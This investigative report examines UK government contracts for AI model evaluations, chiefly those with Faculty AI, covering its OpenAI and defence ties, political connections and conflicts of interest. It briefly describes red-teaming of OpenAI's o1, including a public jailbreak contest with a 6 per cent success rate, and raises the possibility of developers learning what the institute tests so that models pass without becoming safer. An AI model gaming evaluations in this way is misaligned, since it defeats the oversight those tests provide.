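Imperial College Projects was to run a human uplift study. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. People with varying knowledge of biology would carry out a laboratory task with the help of Google search, a leading language model or a human expert.

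This design is sensible because it measures what the model adds to a search engine, which a would-be attacker already has. The human expert provides an upper reference point. If people using the model did about as well as those helped by an expert, officials would have good reason to worry.

RAND Europe was to do similar work on computer crime. It is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve the public, and belongs to the American research organisation RAND. DSIT wanted it to measure how much AI helps attackers of different skill levels in the scenarios the institute had prioritised.

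These studies need many participants, which is why Prolific's contracts have grown. In January 2024, DSIT paid the company £220,000 for less than seven weeks of recruitment and use of its online platform (DSIT, 2024). The August 2025 contract was worth £5 million. DSIT said on Find a Tender that it planned about 20 uplift studies under this contract, with an average of 200 people spending around four hours each. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of "human impacts", most with about 1,000 people. DSIT did not define the term, which probably covers effects on people's opinions or wellbeing.

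At those sizes, Prolific would have to find between 24,000 and 44,000 participants. Even if every impact study lasted the maximum 90 minutes, all the studies together would take about 76,000 hours, so £5 million would work out at £66 an hour. Online participants usually earn far less. DSIT may have set £5 million as a ceiling, or allowed for scarce experts and a few very large studies, since it said one study might involve 25,000 people.

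### Companies that help DSIT buy tests

Smarter Society and Capgemini make it harder to tell who writes the institute's evaluations. Most of the £2.3 million that DSIT paid Smarter Society presumably went to the people who wrote the tests, because five months of administration would hardly cost that much. DSIT did not name these people in the notice, which it published almost a year after the work began.

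Capgemini, a large French consultancy, became the institute's "Strategic Business Partner" in December 2024. DSIT (2025) explained that the institute was contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations and wanted support with "flexibility and pace". The contract was worth £1.875 million for less than fifteen weeks, or about £127,000 a week, well above the rate for any of Faculty's priced contracts. Here too the price may include money for other firms, any of which could be working for AI developers without the public having a way to check.

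### Suppliers with ties to AI developers

The government wanted outside testers partly because it did not trust AI companies to judge themselves. In its first progress report, in September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that "a neutral third party" should develop evaluations. Yet one of the partners it announced in that report, the non-profit ARC Evals, had already been an outside tester of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their release. Heidy Khlaaf, who was to lead the work at Trail of Bits, used to work at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model.

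Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy on biological threats, helped OpenAI design a study of whether GPT-4 could assist someone planning a biological attack. OpenAI published the study in January 2024. Gryphon's £392,487 contract with the institute, listed on Contracts Finder (2024), began the same month.

Pattern Labs aimed its business at AI developers from the start. On its website, quoted by PublicTechnology, the company said it gave "labs" confidence that nobody was misusing or stealing their work. It renamed itself Irregular in 2025. In the reports they publish with new models, OpenAI and Anthropic have both credited it with work on cyber-security tests.

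Faculty was therefore not the only contractor to work for both the institute and the companies whose models the institute tests. This overlap is most common among specialists in dangerous abilities. Academic bodies and firms that recruit participants have less influence over what a test measures, so similar ties would matter less in their case.

DSIT hired SaferAI, a French non-profit, to review how the institute assesses risk. The contract on Find a Tender is a rare example of DSIT paying someone to examine the institute itself. It was worth £63,543, about 0.3 per cent of the table's total.

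### Share of the budget and missing contracts

DSIT has spread the £20.9 million in the table over more than two and a half years, and the total is a little under a third of what the institute now receives in one year. But spending has risen quickly, and contracts that began in 2025 total £13.1 million, about a fifth of a year's funding, although DSIT may be paying for the two largest over more than a year.

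The table leaves out three big contracts that may involve little or no testing. DSIT awarded £4.9 million to Amber Labs, a London company, for work that DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) describes only as "Research Unit Strategy Services". It hired the consultancy Frontier Economics for £3 million to provide research and analysis for up to two years, with the institute setting projects as needs arose (DSIT, 2025). Capgemini received £4.1 million for "business change services", which Contracts Finder (2025) connects with a plan to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers do not run from day to day. The three contracts cost £12 million in total, more than the £10.1 million that DSIT committed to everyone in the table except Prolific and the intermediaries.

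The list of evaluation contracts is incomplete. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for research on private data, named all 11 of the Taskforce's partners in 2023. Only five of them, or their affiliates, have known contracts: Faculty, Advai, Gryphon Scientific, Trail of Bits and RAND. The other six include ARC Evals and Apollo Research, which both specialise in testing advanced models. Some partners may have worked unpaid or lent staff, as the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project did.

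Grants are missing too, including those from the Challenge Fund, which DSIT (2025) opened to experts around the world. Other contracts may be hard to find because of careless filing. Officials entered the price as the title of the notices for FutureHouse and for Prolific's largest contract, and they filed Advai's notice, *AI Safety Institute* (2023), under BEIS, the abolished business department. Finding more contracts with other firms would reduce Faculty's share of the total, while adding the unpublished price of Faculty's December 2024 order would increase it.

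## Faculty's customers in government, defence and industry

The institute was a small customer of Faculty's. Its known contracts were worth about 4 per cent of the company's sales in the year to March 2024 and about 1 per cent in the following year. Faculty's other customers included government departments, the armed forces and private companies, one of which was OpenAI, whose models the institute tests.

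### What the Guardian reported

In January 2025 the Guardian's Jasper Jolly reported that Faculty was developing AI for military drones as well as testing models for the institute. His main evidence was a press release from Hadean, a British company that makes simulation software for armed forces. Hadean had announced a partnership with Faculty more than a year earlier, but few people outside the defence industry seem to have noticed.

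Jolly added two things that were not in the release. The first was that the Guardian understood the work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. Newspapers use that wording for information they trust but cannot attribute to a named person, so the claim carries less weight than an on-the-record statement. It also applied only to the Hadean work.

The second was Faculty's response when he asked whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force. Faculty did not answer, and it declined to give more details of its defence work, citing confidentiality agreements. The refusal is weak evidence either way, because military customers often forbid suppliers to discuss their contracts. A firm that did no lethal work might also have refused to answer, although it would have had a good reason to ask its customers for permission to say that it did none.

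The report established that Faculty worked on drone technology and tested AI models for the government during the same period. It left open whether any of the drones were weapons, who the military customers were and whether anything Faculty built had gone into service. Jolly quoted critics of Faculty's overlapping roles and the company's response, but did not report that the defence work had affected any test for the institute.

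The Guardian disclosed that its owner, the Scott Trust, had invested in Mercuri, a venture capital firm with a minority stake in Faculty. If anything, this gave the newspaper a reason to treat Faculty gently.

### The drone work with Hadean

Hadean (2023) announced its partnership with Faculty on 27 November 2023, 24 days after Faculty's contract for the Bletchley Park summit ended. The two companies were probably discussing it while Faculty was still working for the Taskforce.

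Hadean said Faculty had experience putting AI models onto drones and other "edge devices", which run a model on board instead of sending data to a distant computer. This matters for military drones because an enemy may jam their radio links.

Hadean supplied a simulated world. A model that recognises lorries from the air needs many pictures of them in different light and weather, and real military footage is scarce. A simulation can produce such pictures in bulk and label them automatically, because the software sets each lorry's position. The companies could then test the trained model in other simulated scenes before anyone flew a drone.

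They planned to use this method for "subject identification, tracking object movement, and exploring autonomous swarming". Subject identification means working out who or what is in the camera's view. In a swarm, many drones coordinate their movements without a separate pilot for each one.

All of these abilities would be useful on a drone that searches for flood survivors, and a drone that attacks people would need them too, since it must find and follow a target before it can strike. The Guardian's understanding about weapons targeting could therefore be correct even if a customer later combined Faculty's software with a weapon. Hadean did not name a military customer for the joint work, give a price or describe a finished product.

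Later coverage sometimes made the work sound more aggressive. Army Recognition's *How UK Government Relies on Private Sector to Develop AI Technologies* changed Hadean's "subject identification" to "target identification".

### Other defence customers

Faculty began to consider defence work in about 2019. Two years later it hired Andrew van der Lem, a former senior civil servant in the business department, to develop this work. His team later grew from nothing to about 70 people, according to *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025), an interview for the news site Sifted.

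Coulter put that at more than a fifth of Faculty's staff. Endole's *Faculty Science Limited*, a summary of the company's accounts, lists 372 employees for the year to March 2025, which would make the share nearer 19 per cent. On either figure, defence was a substantial part of the business by then.

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, the Ministry of Defence's unit for spreading the use of AI, was an early customer. Faculty tried out AI on six projects for it. In one, Faculty worked out how often satellites needed to send information back to Earth, which greatly reduced the data they had to transmit.

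*Faculty Science Ltd*, a profile published by the defence industry's trade body, ADS Group, lists two more customers. One is UK Strategic Command, which ran services shared by the army, navy and air force. The other is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency. Faculty's website quotes Dstl's praise for Discovery, a system that helps analysts spot new developments early.

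Van der Lem told Coulter that staff could opt out of defence projects. He estimated that dozens might do so but said that nobody had walked out or threatened to resign over the work. He also said Faculty worked only with countries allied with the UK. He said many people had treated the Guardian's report as an advertisement.

Faculty's marketing bears on the question the company would not answer for the Guardian. In *AI for the frontline*, Faculty says it automates "elements of the Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage and Assess process". The process is a standard military sequence for an attack, often called the kill chain. Forces find a possible target, fix its position, track it, choose how to attack it, attack, and check the result.

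Faculty does not specify which elements it automates, but it mentions machine-learning sensors in the same sentence, which suggests the first three. A company that only detected and followed objects could honestly describe its work this way. Even so, Faculty was offering to help with attacks, not only with satellites or supplies. The same page advertises electronic warfare, including ways to detect enemy drones, and software for military planning and office work.

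Faculty took on more defence work after the Guardian's report. On 12 May 2025 Leonardo UK, part of the Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo, announced a partnership with Faculty. UK Defence Journal reported that the first projects would apply machine learning to military sensors.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence chose Faculty as one of 26 suppliers for a framework that will be the main way of buying software for Asgard, a British Army programme. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the framework covers the "Decide" stage of a cycle in which forces sense a target, decide what to do and act. The ministry has said Asgard will give soldiers "rapid targeting and decision support".

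This is the clearest public link between Faculty and targeting, but it does not show that Faculty has built a targeting system, because a place on a framework does not guarantee work. Contracts Finder (2026) gives a ceiling of £180 million for all suppliers together, with no commitment to spend it, and lists each firm's contract at a nominal £1.

The type of work is also uncertain. Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* sets out the framework's five categories, which range from applications for "mission-critical" use to training and technical advice. The ministry did not publish which category Faculty won a place in, and it may also use the framework for purchases unrelated to Asgard.

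Hadean and Deloitte are also on the list. Deloitte writes chemistry and biology tests for the institute, so Faculty is not the institute's only contractor on the Asgard framework. Faculty's known work for the institute had probably ended by mid-2025, so its place on the framework is better evidence of the direction of its business than of a conflict of interest at the time.

### Civilian departments

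Faculty has civilian customers across much of central government. *Faculty Science Limited*, a profile on Digital Marketplace, the government's website for buying technology, lists the Home Office, the National Crime Agency, the former business department and the Land Registry. In another profile on the site, Faculty names the Department for Education, DSIT and the NHS, and says it has delivered more than 100 AI systems and projects across government. Its best-known NHS work was a system that predicted demand for hospital care during the pandemic.

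One education contract was worth more than all the institute's priced orders combined. According to Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’*, the Department for Education paid Faculty £3 million to build a collection of curriculum material and pupils' assessments. Developers would use it to make AI tools for marking work and planning lessons. Faculty said it would use pupils' work only with parents' consent and would anonymise the data.

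The "EU Reset" contract of August 2025 was worth £1.5 million. BidSonar, a website that tracks public tenders, lists the buyer as the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. The department wanted "proof of concept" services, which means building small trial versions to test whether an idea works. Contracts Finder lists the contract's term as 14 August 2025 to 13 August 2027.

The institute's orders were not unusually large for Faculty. BidStats, which collects procurement notices, puts the median value of Faculty's professional-services contracts in the year to spring 2025 at £750,000 and the maximum at £8 million. The institute's safeguards survey cost less than half the median.

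### How much Faculty depended on the institute

Jolly counted government contracts worth at least £26.6 million, including work for the NHS and the departments for health, education and culture. The institute's three priced contracts come to about 7 per cent of that. Without the largest, from January 2024, the share would be about 3 per cent.

Computing gave a much higher total of about £45 million in public sector contracts over three years. The totals may differ because one count used the maximum value of some contracts or the other missed some. The institute's share of the higher total would be about 4 per cent.

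Both totals cover several years, so they do not show how much Faculty relied on the institute at any one time. Annual sales are a better measure. The Guardian reported sales of £32 million and a loss of £4.4 million for the year to March 2024. Sales rose by 29 per cent the following year, according to accounts summarised by Endole, and BusinessCloud reported a pre-tax loss of £3.8 million.

The table compares those sales with the institute's published prices. It divides the January 2024 contract between the two years by the number of contract days in each, and leaves out the unpriced December 2024 order.

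| Year to 31 March | Faculty's sales | Loss | Institute's priced work | Share of sales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | £32.4 million | £4.4 million | about £1.4 million | 4.4% |
| 2025 | £41.7 million | £3.8 million | about £0.4 million | 1.0% |

The missing order would have had to bring in nearly £1.7 million by the end of March 2025 to lift the institute's share to 5 per cent that year. That is unlikely, because none of the priced orders was worth that much.

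Faculty could therefore have lost the institute as a customer without serious damage to its income, so it had little financial reason to tell the institute what it wanted to hear. It would also have had a financial reason to favour a larger customer if that customer's interests had clashed with the institute's.

The contracts may still have been worth more to Faculty than their price. A firm that tests AI for the government can cite that work when it bids for other contracts, and van der Lem's remark about free advertising suggests that even critical coverage helped.

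Faculty depended much more on the government as a whole. Computing's total averages £15 million a year, nearly half of Faculty's sales in the year to March 2024. The comparison is rough because a contract's published value may differ from what the department pays.

Faculty's losses were not necessarily a sign of trouble, since the company had raised more than £40 million from investors and was hiring quickly, with 66 more employees in the year to March 2025 than in the year before. But its cash fell by £5.1 million that year, to just under £12 million, and it could not have sustained that for many years without new investment or higher profits.

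### OpenAI and other companies

Faculty does not train its own large general-purpose models. Jolly described its business as reselling other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advising customers on how to use them. In the 2023 release, Hadean called Faculty OpenAI's "first implementation partner", meaning a firm that helps customers use OpenAI's models. The ADS Group profile calls it OpenAI's "only Technical Partner". Both descriptions are promotional, and the second may be out of date.

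OpenAI has also used Faculty as a tester. Jolly reported that Faculty tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. The Stack noted that Faculty's website carried praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for Faculty's red-teaming. Faculty was therefore responsible for looking for faults in OpenAI's models while also gaining, as a reseller, when customers chose them.

The o1 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, outlines what the outside testers did but does not specify Faculty's share of the work (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI said it had worked with several outside organisations and individuals, listed in the acknowledgements. They looked for signs of deception, skill at AI research, hacking ability and answers that broke OpenAI's rules. They tested the model in ordinary use and under deliberate attack, through a testing interface or OpenAI's API, which lets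 other software send requests to a model.

OpenAI's section on outside testing had separate passages on Gray Swan, Apollo Research and METR. Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 6 per cent of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed no result in that section to Faculty, so the public cannot tell what Faculty examined or whether it found anything serious.

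OpenAI gave testers access to early versions of o1 between October and early December 2024. Faculty began the institute's safeguards survey during that period, on 11 November. OpenAI says the institute itself tested a version of o1 before release, but the system card does not include the results.

Faculty was therefore probably helping OpenAI look for weaknesses in a new model around the time it started the survey, although the survey may not have covered o1. Faculty may have tested o1-preview, an earlier version that OpenAI opened to testers in August and September, rather than the final model.

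Faculty also had links to AI developers other than OpenAI. By March 2025 it had a partnership with the French developer Mistral, in which each company would introduce the other to possible customers in its home market. Van der Lem saw military uses for models like Mistral's, such as predicting how farmers might react to a tank crossing their fields. Anthropic was also a client by January 2026, according to City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy*.

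Faculty's other industrial customers have attracted less attention because they have little to do with AI safety. The company claimed more than 300 customers worldwide in 2023. A more recent example is the Swiss drug company Novartis, which uses Faculty's Frontier software to plan and run clinical trials.

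## Faculty's political connections

Faculty has had ties to senior people in both main British parties. The best known date from 2016 to 2020, when the company worked with Dominic Cummings and a Conservative minister owned some of its shares. In 2024 it lent staff to Labour's Peter Kyle and to DSIT, the department he went on to lead. No published evidence shows that a politician influenced the institute's choice of Faculty. Two people with senior roles at the institute, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, had also invested in the company, though this is less well known.

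### Vote Leave and Dominic Cummings

Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum, paid Faculty £114,000. Cummings, who directed the campaign, recruited the company to provide data science. Ben Warner, whose brother Marc is Faculty's chief executive, did the work, according to East Devon Watch's *Government paid Vote Leave AI firm to analyse UK citizens’ tweets* (2020), which reprints a Guardian report.

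Cummings remained a Faculty customer after the referendum. The Independent reported that his private consultancy, Dynamic Maps, paid Faculty nearly £260,000 over 2018 and 2019. The payments are evidence of a close business relationship, but not of Faculty paying for influence.

Ben Warner then ran the Conservative Party's private computer model for the 2019 general election, which predicted that the party would win 364 seats (it won 365). After the election he became a data science adviser in Downing Street, where Cummings was already the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

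Critics saw a conflict of interest when Faculty began to win government work. The Guardian counted at least seven contracts in 18 months, worth almost £1 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining* summarises the same report but puts the total at about £280,000. In a statement that technlogienews (2020) reposted from the Guardian, Faculty replied that it had "strong governance procedures" against conflicts of interest and had won all its government contracts properly. The company also says it gave up political work in 2019.

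The number of contracts does not show whether Faculty benefited from favouritism. Cummings had seen the company's work and could have recommended it honestly, but an official could also have chosen it to please him. In any case, Cummings had left Downing Street by mid-November 2020, almost three years before Faculty's first contract with the Frontier AI Taskforce.

### Work during the pandemic

In early 2020 NHSX, the unit that then ran digital policy for the health service, hired Faculty for £930,000 to help set up an AI laboratory. It soon moved the company to work on the Covid-19 Data Store, a collection of NHS data that ministers used to make decisions. The government published this contract in June, hours before the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaigners Foxglove were due to start court proceedings over its secrecy.

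Faculty's second NHSX contract, worth £2.3 million, ran from 1 April to 30 September. It was awarded through G-Cloud, a government framework under which a buyer need not publish a tender but must record how it chose the supplier. Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020) reported that NHSX had no record of its reasons for choosing Faculty and that the contract did not appear on Contracts Finder until 4 September. NHSX officials replied that the Department of Health and Social Care had awarded the contract and followed due process.

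The housing ministry paid Faculty another £400,000 for work that might include analysing credit scores, utility bills and social media posts. Paul reports in *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty* that the ministry invited bids but no other company competed. According to other accounts, the ministry awarded the contract without competition, and officials justified this by citing an urgent need for analysts.

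Marc Warner also attended a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the committee that gave the government scientific advice on the pandemic. His brother attended SAGE too. Critics objected that a private company might influence policy by attending. Marc Warner said he had gone at the request of his client, the NHS, and would attend whatever meetings it found useful. Infosecurity Magazine described him as an observer for NHSX. That is a plausible reason for a contractor working on hospital data to be there, and nobody has published evidence that he used the meeting to seek work.

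### Lord Agnew's shares and the ethics board

Theodore Agnew, a Conservative peer, owned £90,000 of Faculty's shares, which he had bought in 2016. He became a Cabinet Office minister in February 2020 and oversaw the Government Digital Service, which had to approve other departments' spending on digital technology above £100,000. The service had itself awarded Faculty two contracts, worth £185,000 in total, before he arrived. John Nash, a former Conservative minister, was another investor in Faculty.

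Spotlight on Corruption's *Are conflicts of interest being managed properly in government during COVID-19?* warned about this overlap. The campaign group acknowledged that the contracts it then knew of were each too small to need the service's approval. The £2.3 million NHSX contract was well over the limit. If the usual rule applied during the emergency, the contract needed approval from staff who answered to a Faculty shareholder, although they could have given it without consulting him.

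Agnew had declared the shares in the House of Lords register and at first resisted calls to sell them. He gave up control of them on 23 August 2020, nearly five months into the six-month NHSX contract, by putting them into a blind trust, where trustees manage investments without telling the owner what they do. He remained entitled to any profit.

Spotlight on Corruption's *Briefing Blind Trusts 2023* (2023) explains that politicians commonly use blind trusts to keep investments while in office. The trusts work best for a varied portfolio that the trustees can buy and sell freely. Shares in a private company are harder to sell, and a minister who has just handed them over can reasonably assume that he still owns them. Under the trust, Agnew no longer decided whether to sell his Faculty shares, but he did not necessarily lose his financial interest in the company's success.

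A conflict of interest also arose at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, which chose to hire Faculty while a Faculty executive sat on its board. Faculty said he had recused himself from the decision. The job was probably a study of ways to reduce bias in algorithms used in recruitment and financial services, which the centre described in a notice in the European procurement journal TED (2020). Recusal is the normal remedy, but the people who made the decision would still have known that it concerned a colleague's employer.

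### What the auditors examined

The strongest evidence in Faculty's favour comes from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament. It found that ministers with potential conflicts of interest had declared them properly, and it found "no evidence of their involvement in procurement decisions or contract management". This finding deserves more weight than a denial from a minister or a company, because auditors can demand files that journalists never see.

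The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) examined in detail 20 contracts that showed signs of risk, including three of Faculty's: a £2.3 million contract with NHSX, a £400,000 contract with the housing ministry and a smaller one with the business department. Spotlight on Corruption's *Government must get a grip on conflicts of interest in public procurement* puts the total value of the three at £2.9 million.

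The auditors covered procurement up to 31 July 2020. They did not judge whether the contracts were good value, and they warned against generalising from their sample to all government procurement. Their finding about involvement concerned ministers, so it does not show whether Cummings and Ben Warner, who were advisers, were involved.

Poor records also limit what can be concluded from "no evidence". Notes to the National Audit Office (NAO) press release *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* report that the buyers of two of Faculty's three contracts had no record of considering conflicts of interest. NHSX, the third buyer, had considered them and found none, but it could not document why it chose Faculty. If a minister had recommended the company, such incomplete records might well not show it. The NAO said it could not give assurance that departments had managed the risks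 adequately in every case.

In the UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week's NAO report*, ministers said they "completely reject" the claim that ministers had conflicts of interest, and quoted the National Audit Office (NAO) in support. The NAO's finding was narrower than that. It had found no sign that ministers with potential conflicts had acted on them.

### Staff on loan to Labour

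Faculty's clearest tie to Labour is to Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary after the July 2024 election. While he was in opposition, the company lent him an employee for one day a week from 1 May to 28 June, to provide technical expertise and research AI policy. *Peter Kyle*, a web page compiling his registered interests, shows that he declared this as a £36,000 donation on the day it began.

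The valuation is strangely high. One day a week over that period comes to eight or nine days, or at least £4,000 a day. Public Digital, a technology consultancy, lent Kyle someone for four days a week over three months, which he declared at £33,280, or about £640 a day. Faculty may have used its client rate, while Public Digital may have used something closer to a salary. The high valuation made the gift more conspicuous, so it doesn't suggest that anyone wanted to hide it.

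Faculty placed a mid-level employee in DSIT itself for four months in October 2024. openDemocracy, which revealed this in *Tony Blair Institute sent staff to work* (2026), could not establish whether the employee was the same person who had worked for Kyle. The government would not tell openDemocracy what the employee had done there, and Faculty did not respond.

Such loans can quickly give a department an expert when it is short of technical staff, and can show the expert's employer how the department works and what it may want to buy. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, told openDemocracy that the government was letting large technology companies establish themselves at every level. A government spokesperson replied that it made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise, and that secondees had to follow the usual propriety and ethics rules.

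Faculty's government business has grown under Labour. openDemocracy identified the company's two largest public contracts as a £6 million deal with the Department for Education and a £4.5 million deal with the housing ministry, both won since the election. Kyle ran neither department, and Faculty had been winning public contracts for years under the Conservatives. The growth is therefore weak evidence that the donation brought Faculty any benefit.

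### Ministers and the institute's contracts

In March 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle had recused himself from decisions about Faculty. Feryal Clark, the junior minister, did not say whether he had, but answered that he had "no role in awarding this contract" and that DSIT officials had run the procurement without ministers' involvement. Clark valued the contract at £2,344,378 and said it began in February 2024, before Labour took office. Faculty made its donation to Kyle about three months after the contract began, so the donation cannot explain the award.

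That value does not match any of the institute's priced orders and is more than twice that of the January 2024 contract, so Clark was probably describing a different purchase. She did not mention the institute. She gave the same reply to a companion question about Kyle's discussions with the Education Secretary, so the contract may have had more to do with schools than with AI safety. Her answer does not show what role, if any, Kyle had in the two orders DSIT placed with Faculty for the institute after he took charge.

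The DSIT secondment was awkwardly timed. DSIT awarded Faculty the safeguards survey on 16 October 2024 and dated its next order 20 December, and the secondment overlapped with at least the second. Bids for the survey closed in September, before the employee arrived, so inside knowledge is unlikely to have shaped Faculty's tender. The December order is harder to assess because DSIT has not published how it chose the supplier. But DSIT is a large department, and no published source shows that the employee worked in the institute or its commercial team.

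### Shareholders at the institute

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, owned part of Faculty when he became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023. When the UK government (2023) announced his appointment, it said he would sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large models behind chatbots) or safety tools for them. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he also sold his stake in Faculty "despite not being in scope". DSIT's view that Faculty fell outside the Taskforce's work soon looked mistaken, because the Taskforce was paying Faculty for AI safety research within three months.

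Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest. DSIT did not publish the date on which he sold his Faculty shares, so he may still have owned them when the company won its first contract that September. But he had little to gain from the award, because DSIT fixed the sale price of the shares at their June 2023 value.

Matt Clifford, another technology investor, kept his shares for longer. He was the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley Park summit, for which DSIT hired Faculty in September 2023. He also chaired ARIA, a government research funding agency, whose *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) shows that he was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board by 8 September, three days after Faculty's contract began. He later sat on the institute's advisory board.

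DSIT required Clifford to try to sell his Faculty shares when he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. It recorded the sale that February in an update to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). He therefore held shares in Faculty when DSIT ordered the safeguards survey, and probably when it placed the December order. He may well have held them during both direct awards too, but DSIT did not publish the date he bought them.

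The terms of his sale were also looser than Hogarth's. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* capped the price at his stake's value when he signed the agreement. The cap stopped him from profiting from his new job, but not from any rise in Faculty's value while he was advising the institute. But the institute's contracts were a small part of Faculty's sales and would have added little to the value of his stake.

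The same declaration lists an indirect holding in Hadean, Faculty's partner in its drone work. It also barred Clifford from public procurement decisions while he was the Prime Minister's adviser, but the institute had already placed its known orders with Faculty. He told Democracy for Sale, for its article *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, that he believed DSIT's measures managed any conflict in his work on the government's AI plan. He resigned from ARIA in September 2026 after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

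A freedom of information request in 2024 named another Faculty shareholder with a position in DSIT, the investor Saul Klein. DSIT's *Response* (2024) said he had declared his interests in the department's annual report. The department held no correspondence about the declaration between him and its most senior official from March and April 2023, the months the request covered.

DSIT has not published anything to suggest that Hogarth, Clifford or Klein helped choose Faculty. Any such influence would have mattered most for the two direct awards, when officials had no rival bids to compare. Records of who first suggested Faculty in the summer of 2023, and who approved the award, would largely settle the question.

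## Whether a contractor with many clients can be independent

Faculty probably had a conflict of interest when it surveyed AI safeguards for the institute in the winter of 2024–25, because OpenAI was both its client and an obvious subject for the survey. Nobody has published evidence that this changed what Faculty told the institute. Its defence work gives much less reason to doubt its testing, although people can object to that work on other grounds. UK procurement law deals mainly with conflicts among the people who choose a supplier, so the main known protection was a standard contract clause requiring Faculty to report its own conflicts.

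### Three types of conflict

An organisational conflict of interest exists when a firm's other business could bias its work for a client or give it an unfair advantage. It can arise even if every employee is honest and owns no shares. Suppose a surveyor inspects a house for a buyer while the surveyor's firm earns most of its fees from the estate agent selling the house. The buyer would want to know about those fees before relying on the report.

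The United States has unusually detailed rules on the subject. Under *9.505 General rules*, part of the federal purchasing regulations in force in March 2026, officials must guard against "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment" and against unfair competitive advantage. Case law on these rules has produced three categories, as lawyers explain in Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*:

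- Impaired objectivity means that a firm has a reason to give biased advice, for example because it is judging a client's product.
- Unequal access to information means that a firm has learned something from the government that could help it win a contract and that its rivals do not know.
- Biased ground rules means that a firm has helped to shape the requirements for a contract it may then bid for.

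Three US agencies proposed formal definitions along these lines in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The US government left them out when it rewrote the relevant part of its regulations, but the council in charge of the regulations plans to issue a policy on the subject later, according to Fox Rothschild. None of this binds a British department, but the categories help to distinguish complaints about Faculty that people often treat as the same.

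The US Congress had ordered the definitions in its *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act* (2022). The consultancy McKinsey had advised the US drug regulator while also working for opioid manufacturers. Experts told ProPublica that, until recently, few people had considered how the rules applied to a contractor's corporate clients. Tillipman (2024), a specialist in government procurement, welcomed the Act in testimony to a Senate committee.

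The McKinsey case resembles Faculty's because one firm worked for both a public body and companies whose products that body examines. But the drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market, and the institute has no such power over an AI model. Another example in the US proposal is closer to Faculty's case. In it, a contractor supports an agency on a subject while working for others with "a competing interest" in it. OpenAI and the institute both want to find faults before a model's release. Their interests are more likely to differ over how serious a fault is and who should hear about it.

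The US agencies also proposed, sensibly, that officials should disqualify a firm only on hard facts about its interests and the job, not on "mere innuendo and supposition" or because it could in theory act in bad faith.

### Judging a client's product

Faculty's job in the safeguards survey was to map the ways into selected AI systems and the defences against attack. For its ties to OpenAI to do harm, five things would have to be true:

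1. The survey covered an OpenAI system.
2. Faculty stood to gain or lose from how that system looked.
3. Its staff had to use judgement, such as deciding whether a weakness was serious enough to include.
4. They used that judgement in OpenAI's favour, deliberately or not.
5. The institute's researchers missed the bias and tested or advised differently as a result.

The first three are likely. The survey covered closed-source systems, so leaving out OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would have been strange. Faculty resold OpenAI's models and had tested one for the company. A catalogue of defences also requires many small decisions about what to include. There is no public evidence for the last two, so the known facts support a claim of a conflict of interest but not of a biased result.

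Faculty may also have faced what auditors call a self-review problem. It was probably looking for faults in an OpenAI model at around the time the survey began. If the survey covered the same model, Faculty would have been describing defences it had already been paid to test, and a newly discovered weakness might have embarrassed the company.

Faculty also had an incentive to exaggerate the weaknesses of AI systems, because it sells safety testing. This would not necessarily cancel out a bias towards OpenAI. A survey could be too lenient on OpenAI, its client, and too harsh on developers that were not clients. Such a survey would be a poor guide to where the institute should look first.

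### Using what it learned elsewhere

The survey would have shown Faculty which attacks worried the institute's Safeguards team, and knowing this could have helped the company bid for more work. Faculty's access would count as unequal under the US proposal only if the information came from the government, was unavailable to rival bidders and gave Faculty an unfair advantage in a particular competition.

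Skill gained from earlier contracts would not be enough. The US agencies call this a "natural advantage" and accept that a firm already doing a job will often have one. DSIT dated its next order with Faculty less than six weeks after the survey started, which left little time for the survey to help with a bid. DSIT also removed the project name, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two jobs were related.

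A more worrying possibility falls outside the US definition, which is about winning government contracts. Faculty's staff could have told an AI developer what the institute was likely to test, helping the developer's model to do well without becoming safer. This would probably have breached their duty of confidence, and no published evidence suggests that it happened.

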